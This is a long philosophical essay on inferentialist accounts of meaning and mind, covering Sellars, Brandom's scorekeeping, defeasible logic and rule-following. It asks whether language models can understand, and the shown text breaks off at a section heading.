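# Giving and Asking for Reasons: Inferentialist Accounts of Mind and Whether Machines Can Understand

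## What does it mean to say that a mind gives and asks for reasons?

Inferentialism is the view in the philosophy of language and mind that the content of a claim depends on its place in reasoning, that is, on what follows from it, what supports it and what it rules out. For example, the claim that it is raining implies that the streets will be wet, and a dry windowsill is evidence against it. For inferentialists, thinking or believing something means taking a position of this kind, which other people can ask one to give reasons for, and giving it up when the reasons against it are stronger. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars set out the modern form of the idea in the 1950s. Robert Brandom, his colleague at the University of Pittsburgh, developed it into a full theory of language, and John Haugeland, who also taught there, applied related ideas to artificial intelligence.

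*Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (Brandom, 2018) contrasts this approach with an older one that starts from representation and models meaning on the relation between a picture and the thing pictured. Inferentialists accept that thoughts are about things, but they think philosophers should explain reasoning first and aboutness afterwards.

### The parrot and the reporter

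Brandom's standard illustration is a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever something red is in view, as reliably as any human observer. A person would say "That's red" of the same things, but she also knows that a red thing is coloured and cannot be green all over, and she would take back her report if she learned that the lamp overhead was red. The parrot knows none of this, so on Brandom's account it responds reliably to red things but has no concept of red.

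In *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing*, Brandom compares the parrot to a thermostat, which responds to cold rooms as reliably as the parrot responds to red things. Even iron responds differently to different surroundings, rusting in some and not in others, but no one would say it has the concept of damp.

Two further examples in Brandom's lectures show what is missing. In the first, a wand's handle lights up whenever it points at something "grivey". Cats and doorknobs are grivey, but dogs and window shades are not. The wand's holder could apply the word infallibly and still have no idea what she had found out about a cat, because nothing follows from a thing's being grivey. In the second, someone is clearing an attic full of boxes with red, yellow and green stickers. She learns very little from the stickers until she finds out that red means discard, green means keep and yellow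 means look again. Once she knows this, the stickers describe the boxes instead of only labelling them.

Brandom adds that learning does not close this gap. A system may learn to discriminate flexibly, or to pick out elaborate combinations of features, but it has mastered only more complicated labels until something follows from applying them. Consciousness does not close the gap either. Unlike the thermostat, the parrot is awake and presumably sees the colours, but Brandom notes in *Centrality of Sellars Two Ply Account of Observation* that for Sellars's purposes this difference has no essential bearing on knowledge.

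One objection is that the parrot's squawk does support an inference, since anyone who hears it can conclude that something red is nearby. Brandom replies that the listener is using the parrot as she would use a photocell, whose behaviour goes along with the presence of red. When a man called John reports that the traffic light is red, she can use what he said, and not just the fact that he said it, as a premise in her own reasoning. That seems right about how people treat parrots, but it does not settle what would have to change before a listener was correct to treat a noise as testimony, which is most of the difficulty with machines.

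### From Kant to Brandom

As Brandom reads him, Immanuel Kant is the source of the idea that judging involves responsibility. Logicians before Kant began with terms, combined terms into judgements and combined judgements into inferences. Kant began with the judgement because it is the smallest thing for which a thinker can be responsible. Saying the word "red" on its own doesn't commit a speaker to anything. Kant also took concepts to be rules that determine how one ought to apply them, so a person who applies a concept submits to a standard by which she may be wrong.

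Sellars applied this line of thought to perception in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956). He attacked what he called the Myth of the Given, the idea that some knowledge, typically of what is before one's eyes, presupposes no other knowledge. His test case was the report "This is green". On the simplest theory, the report expresses knowledge if the speaker has a settled tendency to make it when, and only when, she is looking at something green in standard conditions. Sellars connects this theory with what the philosopher H. H. Price had called the "thermometer view", and he sets two requirements that it must meet. First, the report must have authority, and reliability may be enough for that, since others can infer from the report that something green is there. Second, the speaker must recognise that authority, so she must know that her saying "This is green" is a good sign of green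 things, and know something about the conditions in which people can judge colours by looking.

If Sellars is right, nobody can know a fact by observation without knowing a good deal else. This seems to start a regress, because the speaker presumably learned that she was reliable from earlier observations, which would have needed the same backing. Sellars answers that the earlier episodes need not have been knowledge when they happened. A child says "green" at green things for a long time out of trained habit. Later, once she has the relevant concepts, she can remember those occasions and cite them as evidence. This stops the regress, but it also implies that a very small child who says that the ball is green does not yet, strictly speaking, know that it is, and some readers will find this unacceptable.

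This answer rests on the essay's most influential idea. Sellars argues that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", the network of justifications in which a person can defend what she says, rather than to describe it empirically. A scientist could describe every event in the parrot's brain without settling whether the parrot knows anything, because that depends on whether it has a place in this network. Sellars also argues that empirical knowledge is rational because inquirers can put any claim "in jeopardy, though not all at once", and correct their claims as they go, rather than because it rests on a foundation.

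Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) is about what a group of speakers must do, whereas Sellars's essay is mostly about what a single reporter must know. In Brandom's account, a speaker who makes a claim takes on a commitment, invites her hearers to rely on it, and must justify it if they challenge her entitlement to it. Brandom calls this practice the game of giving and asking for reasons, and he regards it as essentially social.

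### Sapience, understanding and aboutness

Brandom uses "sentience" for the awareness that people share with cats, the capacity to be awake. He says that, as far as anyone yet knows, only living things have it. He uses "sapience" for conceptual understanding, which the human reporter has and the parrot lacks. Showing that a machine lacks sentience does not by itself show that it lacks sapience, and Brandom lists artificial sapience in non-living computers among the topics his approach should help with.

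Inferentialists treat understanding as a practical ability. A person understands a claim if she can tell what follows from it, what would entitle someone to it and what is incompatible with it. Most people understand "the boiler has failed" to some extent, and a heating engineer understands it better. To believe something is to take it to be true, which for Brandom means treating it as a fit premise for further reasoning. A believer therefore has a commitment for which others can demand reasons. If it proves unsound or clashes with her other commitments, she ought to repair it by withdrawing or changing it. Neither definition includes a feeling of conviction or comprehension.

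Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean aboutness, which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks (Dennett and Haugeland, *Intentionality*, 1987). A thing's intentionality is derived if it comes from those who use or interpret the thing, and original otherwise. The ink marks in a sentence about Napoleon are about him only because people who know of him use the sentence to talk about him. An encyclopedia's intentionality is also derived, and it remains derived if an engineer loads the contents into a computer that answers typed questions, even if a naive user takes the computer for a person.

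Dennett and Haugeland develop the point with a soft-drink machine built in America to accept US quarters. The machine enters a certain internal state whenever it accepts a coin, and if a metal slug produces that state, the machine has made a mistake. Suppose the machine is then moved to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, thickness and composition as the US quarter. Its mechanism is unchanged, but the quarter-balboa is now the right coin, and accepting a US quarter is now a mistake. Only the purposes of the machine's owners and users determine what the state "means" and when it is an error.

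Not everyone accepts that human minds differ from the vending machine in this respect. Daniel Dennett has attacked the idea of original intentionality, and the same encyclopedia entry describes denying it as part of the most promising approach to the subject. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) defends the traditional distinction against Dennett, arguing that his discussion establishes none of his conclusions about the contents of thoughts. Inferentialists need the distinction at least to ask whether, when a computer prints a sentence about Napoleon, the sentence concerns him only because of what human readers and writers do with such sentences.

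### Correct inference and causal role

People often confuse inferentialism with conceptual-role semantics because the two theories sound alike. Conceptual-role semantics identifies the meaning of a state with its causal role inside a head or a machine, which consists of the other states that cause it and the states and actions it causes.

The appeal of conceptual-role theory for artificial intelligence is easy to see from *Semantic engines* (Haugeland, 1981), which describes a computer as an automatic formal system, a device that moves tokens according to rules. It doesn't matter what the tokens are. Haugeland shows that a solitaire game with pegs on a board is, move for move, the same game as one in which the player shifts numbered dominoes between two baskets. It doesn't matter what the tokens mean either, because the rules don't refer to meaning, and considered purely as formal systems,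 chess and algebra are equally meaningless. So something has to be added if a machine's tokens are to mean anything. Conceptual-role theorists propose adding the right pattern of causes and effects among the tokens, perhaps with links to sensors and to action.

The normative inferentialist thinks that this leaves out the difference between what a thinker infers and what she ought to infer. Sellars remarks that if following a rule meant only showing a regularity, thunder would be following a rule when it came after lightning. Similarly, a gambler might believe that a roulette wheel is fair and conclude, whenever red has come up five times in a row, that black is due. This inference is a stable part of his belief's causal role, so on a simple version of conceptual-role semantics it helps determine what he means by "fair". For the normative inferentialist, he means what everyone else means by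 "fair", is committed to the odds being unchanged whether or not he notices, and has made a mistake. A conceptual-role theorist can respond by counting only some of the gambler's dispositions, such as those he would have under ideal conditions. She then has to say which conditions are ideal without relying on the idea of correct inference, and inferentialists doubt that she can.

The two camps are still closely related. Brandom describes his position as "broadly, a form of functionalism", since he too explains content by how speakers use sentences and what role states play. He defines that role by what a speaker is responsible for, whereas the conceptual-role theorist defines it by what causes what.

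Conceptual-role theorists and normative inferentialists can reach opposite verdicts on whether a machine understands. Suppose that an engineer builds a device whose internal states cause one another in the same pattern as a competent English speaker's, and that it runs in a locked room where nobody ever holds it to any standard. A conceptual-role theorist has grounds for saying that it understands English. A normative inferentialist would reply that this describes only regularities, and would ask what makes any of the device's transitions right or wrong. Now suppose that a second device works by a patchwork of shortcuts quite unlike anything in a human head, but defends its claims when challenged and withdraws them when it should. The normative inferentialist may be more willing than the conceptual-role theorist to say that this device understands.

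Philosophers have already applied the causal version to language models. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) report an argument by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill that these systems learn conceptual roles from text. Piantadosi and Hill argue that terms like "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have no clear referents in the world and get their meaning from their links to other concepts, and that human writing is rich evidence of those links. Millière and Buckner think it is unclear whether statistical correlations amount to the required roles or merely simulate them without the normative force. They also point out that the philosopher Ned Block's original version of the theory required roles that connect sensory input with behaviour.

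### The machine in question

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units with an adjustable numerical weight on each connection. As Millière and Buckner explain, developers first train it on an enormous body of text and code to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After this pretraining, the model can continue a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of good responses to requests, and then on people's rankings of its answers, to make it more helpful, honest and harmless. To run the finished model as an agent, they embed it in a program that carries out commands in the model's output, such as a web search or a piece of code, adds the results to the model's input and calls the model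 again, often many times. The program may also store notes in files and feed them back in later sessions, which gives the agent a kind of memory even though the weights normally stay fixed while it works.

Training a system to predict words does not show that it only predicts words and so cannot reason. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy, because the training objective is not a full account of what a system does. The case against the parrot rested on what the bird could not do with its squawk, rather than on how it acquired it. A language model differs from a parrot here, because it answers at length when asked what follows from a thing's being red, or what would count against it. Could an artificial system, and a present-day language model in particular, understand what it says, represent a world or hold beliefs by the inferentialist's standard, or are its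 answers about red just another set of reliable responses?

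## How does keeping track of commitments give a sentence its meaning?

When a person says that something is red, she commits herself to its being coloured, and other people can hold her to that. Brandom builds the theory of meaning in *Making It Explicit* on this fact. He describes conversation as a game in which each participant keeps score of what everyone, herself included, is committed to and entitled to. He takes the comparison from the philosopher David Lewis, who pointed out in 1979 that what a speaker can properly say depends on what she and others have already said, much as the correct next move in a baseball game depends on the score so far. Whatever she says then changes the score again. For Brandom, knowing what a sentence means is knowing how asserting it changes the score.

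### Making a claim and standing by it

Suppose Mina tells Tom that the pharmacy is open this afternoon. Because she has committed herself to this claim, Tom may use it as a premise in his own reasoning or repeat it to someone else, and Mina must justify it if somebody challenges it. Brandom combines this permission and obligation by saying that a speaker exercises her authority to make herself responsible.

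Tom will normally treat Mina as entitled to her claim without asking for her reasons, and Brandom thinks he is right to. If a claim had no standing until the speaker justified it, neither would the claims she used to justify it, and nobody could begin. So a speaker has entitlement by default and keeps it until someone challenges her. As Horty (2026) summarises the practice in his review of *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons*, a challenger gives reasons against the claim, so just asking "Why?" does not remove the speaker's entitlement. The simplest way to challenge a claim is to assert something incompatible with it, and other people can then challenge that assertion too.

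Mina can respond to a challenge in several ways. She can give a reason, such as that it is Monday and the pharmacy opens on weekdays. She can defer to a source by saying the pharmacist told her, and the pharmacist then has to defend the claim. If she has just walked past and seen customers going in, she can appeal to her reliability as an observer. Or she can withdraw the claim, which also cancels the permission she gave Tom. Deferral makes one person's entitlement depend on another's. If Tom thinks the pharmacy is open only because Mina said so, he loses his entitlement when she loses hers.

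A speaker's commitments go beyond what she would admit to. Suppose a woman says that her train leaves at ten past six, that the station is forty minutes from her office, and that she will be in a meeting at the office until a quarter to six. These claims commit her to the conclusion that she will miss the train. She would deny believing this, and she is behaving as if she will catch it, but a colleague could fairly say that, by her own account, she is going to miss it. Brandom distinguishes the commitments a speaker acknowledges, which she is disposed to avow and act on, from those that follow from them whether or not she has noticed. He thinks the ordinary word "belief" covers both, so he prefers to talk about commitments.

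Brandom (2007), in *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, classifies inferences by their effect on the score. Some preserve commitment, so anyone committed to the claim that a figure is rectangular is also committed to the claim that it is polygonal. Others preserve only entitlement, as in Brandom's example of the sailors' saying about red skies, which Richter (2020) quotes in *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary*. Someone who sees a colourful sunrise is entitled to say that a storm is probable, but may lose that entitlement if the barometer is rising.

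Two claims are incompatible when commitment to one removes entitlement to the other, and Brandom uses this relation to define a stricter kind of inference. "Pedro is a donkey" entails "Pedro is a mammal" because everything incompatible with Pedro's being a mammal, such as his being an invertebrate, is also incompatible with his being a donkey. A claim can also be incompatible with several others taken together, even if it is compatible with each of them separately. "This is a blackberry" is compatible with "This is red" and with "This is ripe", but not with both, because red blackberries are unripe.

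All these are material inferences. They are good because of what words like "rectangular", "donkey" and "ripe" mean, and a speaker can make them without using "if", "not" or "all". Sellars's examples include inferring that one town lies west of another because the second lies east of the first, and inferring that there will be thunder soon because there is lightning now.

### One conversation, scored

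The table shows how Tom might keep score if the conversation about the pharmacy ran to five moves. "Open" stands for the claim that the pharmacy is open this afternoon, and the other labels work the same way.

| Move | Mina | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mina says that the pharmacy is open this afternoon. | Committed and entitled to "open". Also committed to "someone is serving there". | No commitments yet. |
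| 2. Tom objects that it shuts at noon. | Still committed to "open", but must now defend it. | Committed to "shuts at noon". |
| 3. Mina replies that it shuts at noon only on Saturdays, and that today is Monday. Tom accepts this. | Committed and entitled to "Monday" and "open". | Drops "shuts at noon". Committed to "Monday" and "open", and entitled to "open" because Mina is. |
| 4. Tom sees on the calendar that today is a public holiday, and Mina agrees. | Committed to "Monday", "open" and "holiday". Cannot be entitled to both "open" and "holiday". | The same. |
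| 5. Mina says that the pharmacy must be shut, then. Tom agrees. | Committed and entitled to "Monday", "holiday" and "shut". | The same. |

Neither speaker reasoned badly at move 3, because the inference from "Monday" to "open" was good. It is still Monday at move 5, so the holiday defeats the inference without making its premise false. Mina then repairs her commitments by withdrawing "open". She should also withdraw "someone is serving there", unless she has another reason to believe it.

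The clash at move 4 does not settle which claim Mina should withdraw. She could have kept "open" and replied that the calendar was last year's. The philosopher Gilbert Harman pointed out that rules about what implies what are not rules for revising beliefs. Mina has to compare her grounds for the two claims, and here the calendar is better evidence than the usual opening hours.

This is only Tom's version of the score. Mina knew about the Saturday hours from the start, so on her own score she did not lose her entitlement to "open" at move 2. Brandom does not assume an official score above the ones the participants keep. But he argues that people other than the speaker must keep score, because otherwise whatever seemed right to her would be right.

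Suppose Tom now discovers that this pharmacy is on duty for the holiday. The speakers should be entitled to "open" again, but Schaefer (2016) argues that Brandom's account does not let a speaker recover lost entitlement, and proposes a change that would. The problem may come from the definition of incompatibility. If commitment to "holiday" removes entitlement to "open", it should keep doing so after the discovery, because both speakers still accept that today is a holiday. Brandom seems to need a kind of incompatibility that further facts can cancel.

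### Why unsound commitments have to go

In *Reason in Philosophy* (2009), Brandom credits Kant with the idea that a person must do three things to count as judging anything at all: remove incompatible commitments (her critical responsibility), draw the consequences of her commitments (her ampliative responsibility), and give reasons for them (her justificatory responsibility). Mina met her justificatory responsibility when she answered Tom's objection, and her critical one when she withdrew "open". The woman with the train to catch has neglected her ampliative responsibility, and until she does the sum she won't see that she also has incompatible commitments to remove. By meeting all three responsibilities, a person joins her judgements into a single point of view, which Brandom takes to be what Kant meant by the unity of apperception.

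Brandom thinks the critical responsibility is part of what gives beliefs their content, rather than something a thinker does to beliefs that already have it. Suppose Tom says that the pharmacy is open and also that it is shut, meaning the same pharmacy at the same time. When Mina points out the clash, he cheerfully repeats both claims and sees no need to give up either. Mina would begin to doubt that he means what she means by "open" and "shut", rather than conclude that he has two beliefs about the pharmacy.

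Part of the meaning of "open" is that it excludes "shut". In Brandom's view, saying that one claim excludes another means that anyone who makes both is obliged to give one up. If Tom has no such obligation, his "open" does not exclude "shut". If he had no such obligation about anything he said, his words would exclude nothing, and Mina would learn as little from them as a parrot learns from its own squawk.

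Everyone has incompatible commitments that they have never noticed, and many people notice a clash and hope it will go away. They still have beliefs, because the obligation to repair incompatible commitments applies to them even when they don't fulfil it. It is harder to say how often a speaker could fail to repair her commitments before others should stop attributing any to her. The answer will matter for machines that repair some clashes and ignore others.

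In 1965 the logician David Makinson described a case in which removing incompatible commitments seems unwise. An author stands by every statement in her book but says in the preface that some of them are bound to be wrong. Her commitments are jointly incompatible, yet she would gain nothing by deleting a sentence at random. I think a defender of Brandom should say that she owes a repair and will make it when someone shows her where the mistake is. On this reading, the critical responsibility does not require immediate consistency, which makes it weaker but more believable.

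Graves argues in *Responsibility and the Unity of Self* that removing incompatible commitments cannot by itself explain how judgements come to be answerable to objects. A novelist could keep consistent notes about an imaginary town, draw out their consequences and give reasons for each entry, without being right or wrong about any real place. So Brandom needs a further account of how the world constrains the score.

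### A logic for reasons that can be defeated

Brandom has twice tried to turn these ideas into a formal logic, first with Alp Aker in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008). As *From inconsistency to incompatibility* (2022) explains, they took incompatibility as basic and said that p implies q whenever everything incompatible with q is also incompatible with p. The example of Pedro the donkey uses the same reasoning. *Cathoristic logic* (2014) stresses that negation is derived in this system, so a community could make incompatible claims before it had a word for "not".

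The earlier system also assumes that a set of incompatible claims stays incompatible whatever one adds to it, which Brandom calls Persistence. This works for "donkey" and "invertebrate", but not for the pharmacy example. If "open" and "holiday" clash, then by Persistence they still clash when the pharmacy is on holiday duty, so nobody can recover entitlement to "open". Persistence also makes implication monotonic, meaning that adding premises never spoils a conclusion. "Monday" could then imply "open" only if "Monday" and "holiday" together implied it too.

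Ulf Hlobil and Brandom drop this assumption in *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2024). For sets of sentences Γ and Δ, they say that Γ implies Δ, written Γ |∼ Δ, when it is out of bounds to accept everything in Γ while rejecting everything in Δ. "Out of bounds" is a normative notion, which in the language of scorekeeping means that nobody can be entitled to that combination of attitudes. If Δ contains several sentences, a person who accepts all of Γ may not reject all of them. If Δ is empty, accepting all of Γ is itself out of bounds, so the same relation that covers implication also covers incompatibility among the sentences in Γ.

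The logician does not work out which combinations are out of bounds. Speakers' practices supply that information, and *A Category-theoretic Reconstruction of Logical Expressivism* (2026) calls it "raw, input data". An exposition of the book by a mathematics institute, Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024), uses the example of "It's a cat" and "It has four legs". With two sentences, there are sixteen ways of choosing a set of premises and a set of conclusions. Seven of the resulting implications are good automatically, because the same sentence appears on both sides and nobody may accept and reject it at once. Logicians call this condition containment. One more has nothing on either side and is good by convention. Of the remaining eight, only one is good:

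It's a cat |∼ It has four legs

The inference from "It's a cat" to "It has four legs" is good, but the conclusion no longer follows if we add the premise "It lost a leg". Monotonicity fails because the extra premise defeats the inference.

Someone who thinks the original inference was never good without a hidden premise would have trouble stating that premise. If it is "All cats have four legs", then an animal that loses a leg stops being a cat. To avoid that result, one could add that the cat has not lost a leg, was born with four, and has not grown a fifth after exposure to radiation. Topos Institute points out that this works only if the list comes to an end, and there is little reason to think that it does. "Cats usually have four legs" is a more plausible premise, but a lost leg can still defeat the inference from it.

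The new system has a practical drawback. Each new sentence multiplies the number of candidate implications by four, so a vocabulary of only twenty sentences has about a trillion. No general rule of monotonicity lets anyone fill in the list from a few entries. This is part of a wider difficulty computers have had with this kind of reasoning.

### What logical words add

Once the material implications are in place, simple rules settle how "if" and "not" behave:

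- Γ |∼ A → B exactly when Γ, A |∼ B.
- Γ |∼ ¬A exactly when Γ, A |∼ with nothing on the right.
- Γ, ¬A |∼ with nothing on the right exactly when Γ |∼ A.

Because "It has four legs" follows from "It's a cat", the rule for the conditional makes "If it's a cat, it has four legs" follow from no premises. The rules for negation let a sentence move from one side of an implication to the other if it is negated. For example, "It's Monday", "It's a holiday" and "The pharmacy is open" are jointly incompatible, so the first two together imply "The pharmacy is not open". The same rules hold when there are other conclusions on the right.

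Brandom holds that the purpose of logical words is to let people state which inferences they endorse. Before a community has the conditional, Tom can endorse the inference from "Monday" to "open" by making it, but nobody can say that it is a good one. With the conditional, he can say that if it is Monday then the pharmacy is open, and Mina can disagree and ask him about holidays. Brandom calls this view logical expressivism. It reverses the more familiar idea that an inference is good because it has a valid logical form. Instead, it treats logic as a tool for describing and criticising inferences that people were already making.

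Classical logic is a special case. If the only good material implications are those that containment requires, so that the non-logical words contribute nothing, the rules give exactly the implications of classical logic. If there are other good material implications, the classical tautologies still hold as long as containment does.

Hlobil and Brandom also have to give up something that most logicians keep. Transitivity, in the version at issue, allows a reasoner who has inferred A from Γ to add A to her premises and draw further conclusions, and to count those as following from Γ. Topos Institute remarks that, under mild assumptions, transitivity brings monotonicity back. The cat shows how:

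1. Cat |∼ four legs. (This is the original inference.)
2. Cat, four legs, lost a leg |∼ four legs. (Containment guarantees this.)
3. Cat, four legs |∼ lost a leg → four legs. (This follows from line 2 by the rule for the conditional.)
4. Cat |∼ lost a leg → four legs. (This follows from lines 1 and 3 by transitivity.)
5. Cat, lost a leg |∼ four legs. (This follows from line 4 by the rule for the conditional.)

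Line 5 is wrong, so we have to drop at least one of the assumptions. Hlobil and Brandom don't assume transitivity, while the designers of most other non-monotonic logics keep it and do without such a strong rule for the conditional. Both choices have drawbacks. People rely on chains of small steps all the time, and without transitivity a chain of good steps can lead to a bad conclusion. But the conditional is supposed to express exactly what endorsing an inference commits a speaker to, and without the strong rule it doesn't.

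### Content as a role

Hlobil and Brandom identify the content of a sentence with its role in all these implications. That role has two parts, one as a premise and one as a conclusion, because what follows from a claim may be quite different from what supports it.

One can write the roles out in full for a very small vocabulary. Suppose everyone takes for granted that the animal is a cat, and the only sentences are "It has four legs" and "It lost a leg". There are again sixteen candidate implications. If one adds "It has four legs" to the conclusions of each, fourteen are good. The two that fail have "It lost a leg" as their only premise and, after the addition, "It has four legs" as their only conclusion. If one adds "It has four legs" to the premises instead, twelve are good. The list of fourteen and the list of twelve together make up the content of "It has four legs" in this vocabulary.

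But "The pharmacy is open" has the same content in a vocabulary where everyone takes for granted that it is Monday and the only other sentence is "Today is a holiday". The two lists match entry for entry, yet the two sentences do not mean the same thing. Topos Institute shows that the talk about cats and legs also matches a pattern of reasoning about states and changes, in which a thing stays in a state unless something has changed, and describes this as a full account of what people meant by that talk. That can't be right, since the same account would fit talk about pharmacies and holidays equally well.

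Inferentialists can answer that real vocabularies are much larger, so they can express differences such as that pharmacies sell medicines and cats don't. But a large pattern of inferences could still in principle fit two different subject matters, and Brandom does not think that relations between sentences are enough to give them meaning. He calls the view that they are enough "hyperinferentialism", and accepts it only for logical words and perhaps some of mathematics. He defends "strong inferentialism", which also takes into account the circumstances in which people correctly apply a word and what they correctly do as a result. For example, a person may call something red because she sees it, without inferring this from anything. Brandom also imagines a culture in which white is the colour of death and people avoid anything associated with death. When they use their word for "white", they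 endorse a connection between seeing white things and shunning them, so their word means something different from the English one. He counts this connection as inferential in a broad sense, although seeing and shunning are not sentences.

### Which inferences count?

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore, critics of inferentialism, asked in *Brandom's Burdens* (2001) which inferences determine what a word means. The meaning of "cat" seems to include the fact that cats are animals, but not the fact that Tom's cat sleeps on the radiator. W. V. Quine had argued in the 1950s that nobody could make this distinction in a way that made any difference to how people use words. So an inferentialist has to either make the distinction despite Quine's argument or accept that every inference helps determine a word's meaning.

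Brandom thinks both options are open. Sellars drew the line by asking which inferences would still hold in other circumstances. If a coin were copper, it would melt at about 1,083°C, so the inference from "copper" to "melts at about 1,083°C" helps to determine the concept of copper. Even if every coin in someone's pocket is copper, a nickel would not turn into copper if it were put there, so the inference from "in the pocket" to "copper" does not count. On this view, scientists who discover a new law of nature change their concepts as well as their beliefs. Brandom accepts this and sees no reason why a theory of meaning should respect everyday ways of talking about meaning.

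In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom takes Quine's option and counts all good inferences toward a sentence's meaning. Hinzen, in *The Pragmatics of Inferential Content*, objects to including those that go beyond what the premises guarantee. Rudolf Carnap had also identified the content of a sentence with its consequences, but he counted only deductive ones. Hinzen argues that if inferences like the one from "Monday" to "open" count too, we can work out what a sentence means only from how people rationally change their minds, and meaning becomes a matter of pragmatics, the study of how people use language. The pharmacy example makes the objection plausible, because a visitor from a town where pharmacies shut on Mondays would reason differently from Mina but would surely understand the word "open". Brandom would not mind the label "pragmatics", since he set out to explain meaning by use, but he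 still has to explain how Mina and the visitor understand each other.

### How can people with different beliefs mean the same thing?

Holism is the view that the meaning of each claim depends on its connections with all the others. Fodor and Lepore think it makes communication impossible. What follows from a claim depends on what else a person accepts. The physicist Ernest Rutherford, for example, believed that electrons orbit the nucleus, and a physicist today doesn't. If conclusions determine meaning, and the two physicists draw different conclusions from "This is an electron", then they mean different things by "electron", and today's physicist cannot disagree with Rutherford.

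The two meanings seem similar, since both physicists would conclude that an electron has a negative charge. Fodor objects that, by the same argument, they also mean different things by "charge" and by every other word, so they share no meanings at all. Brandom thinks this goes too far. The two physicists make the same noises, and both say "electron" when they see lightning and keep away from a bare metal conductor when they think a large current is flowing through it. We can compare their patterns of speech and behaviour, and say how closely they match, without first assuming that any of their words have the same meaning.

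Brandom's main reply is that communication does not require two people to have the same thing in their heads. Suppose a hunter points at an animal and calls it a deer, but his companion can see that it is a horse. She can work out from his belief that he will shoot at it, and from her own that he will hit a horse. She understands him because she can move between his score and her own. When she says that he believes *of a horse* that it is a deer, the words "of a horse" mark the part she takes responsibility for. Brandom thinks this is how talk about what a thought represents gets its use. He compares two people who understand each other to Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers, who perform one dance by doing different steps.

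He also distinguishes a person's conception of copper, meaning the inferences she is disposed to make, from the concept she applies. A player who puts down a counter in a game may commit herself to more than she realises, because the rules determine what the move means. Similarly, anyone who calls a coin copper commits herself to its having copper's melting point, even if she has never heard of it. Mina and the visitor from the other town have different conceptions but apply the same concept, because the facts about pharmacies determine what really follows.

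I think the example of the hunter answers the charge that holism makes communication impossible. People do reason from each other's remarks, and Brandom describes in detail how they could do so without identical meanings. The claim that everyone applies the same concept is more open to dispute, because it depends on there being a fact about which inferences are correct, apart from which ones people treat as correct. But Brandom also says that each person keeps score from her own point of view. If Rutherford and a physicist today disagree about what follows from "electron", each will think his own inferences are correct, and a critic can fairly ask what makes one of them right.

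### How can people understand sentences they have never heard?

Fodor and Lepore's other objection starts from the fact that people constantly produce and understand new sentences. The usual explanation is that meaning is compositional: a listener works out what a sentence means from the meanings of its words and the way they are put together. Fodor and Lepore conclude that the meanings of words must come first. Brandom follows Kant in starting with whole judgements, which sentences express, so he seems to explain meaning in the wrong order.

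Brandom agrees that meaning must be compositional in some sense, but denies that words must be explained first. A learner can start with a limited stock of sentences and notice how replacing one expression with another affects which inferences are good. If swapping "Benjamin Franklin" for "the inventor of bifocals" never turns a good inference into a bad one, the two expressions make the same contribution to meaning. Once she knows what each part contributes, she can combine the parts into sentences she has never met. Brandom compares this to explaining how gases behave by their molecules, then explaining those molecules, and others not yet observed, by their atoms. For sentences built with logical words, the 2024 system gives explicit rules for working out the roles of the whole from the roles of the parts.

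Brandom concedes to Fodor and Lepore that the inferential roles of an expression's parts do not always determine the inferential role of the whole. For example, we cannot infer that an apple is red just from its being ripe, or just from its being a McIntosh, but we can from both together. Someone who knew only how people use "ripe" and "McIntosh" separately would have to look at some apples to discover this. Brandom regards this limit as a fact about languages rather than a defect in his theory, and says that substitution always gives a listener a starting point for understanding a new sentence.

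Critics are unlikely to find this enough. Someone who hears "There is a ripe McIntosh in the piano" for the first time seems to understand it completely at once, even if she does not know what colour the apple will be. But if the sentence's content includes everything that follows from it, she has only partly understood it. Brandom can say that understanding comes in degrees, and that she understands enough to begin reasoning from the claim and to find out more. His critics think she grasps the meaning straight away, and that what she finds out later is facts about apples rather than more of the sentence's meaning.

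## Why would thinking require being held to account by others?

Scorekeeping depends on a difference between the inferences people make and the inferences they ought to make. Without that difference, Rutherford and a physicist today would merely have different habits with the word "electron", and neither could be mistaken about what follows from calling something an electron. Brandom thinks the difference comes from people holding one another to account. He reaches that conclusion through an argument about rule-following in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953).

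### Rules that need further rules

A person who uses a word by following a rule she has in mind can still misinterpret the rule. Wittgenstein compares a rule to a signpost. Nothing on the post settles whether a walker should go the way the finger points or the opposite way, and the walker could misread a note explaining it. Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, sets out the same problem for the word "green". The rule seems to be that the word applies to all and only green things, but a learner could take this to mean green things until midnight tonight and blue things from then on. She could also misinterpret a second rule for interpreting the first, so if applying a rule always required another rule, nobody could apply any rule.

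Chess players can have a complete written rulebook because they already share a language in which to read it. Peregrin (2014) points out in *Inferentialism* that the rules of language cannot all depend on a language people already share. So Brandom concludes that some things people do must be right or wrong before anyone has put a rule into words.

Regularism avoids the regress by dropping the rule in the head and looking only at behaviour. Saul Kripke showed what is wrong with it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic now suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

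- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57.
- x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every sum she has ever done fits both plus and quus. If she meant quus, 5 is the answer that agrees with her past usage. Although the sceptic doesn't expect her to say 5, he asks what fact about her would make it a mistake, and her past sums don't provide one. Brandom calls this the gerrymandering problem, because one can always redraw the pattern of past behaviour to include whatever she does next.

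The relevant fact may be that she was disposed to answer 125 all along, but people are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose that when she is tired she reliably forgets to carry, and answers 115. If her dispositions settle what she means, then when she is tired she means a function for which 115 is the right answer, so she never gets a sum wrong. Brandom thinks this objection defeats the dispositional account. Hattiangadi thinks he rejects the account too quickly, and she ends her paper by recommending that philosophers reconsider dispositions, because she thinks his own theory rests on them.

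### Treating one another's moves as right or wrong

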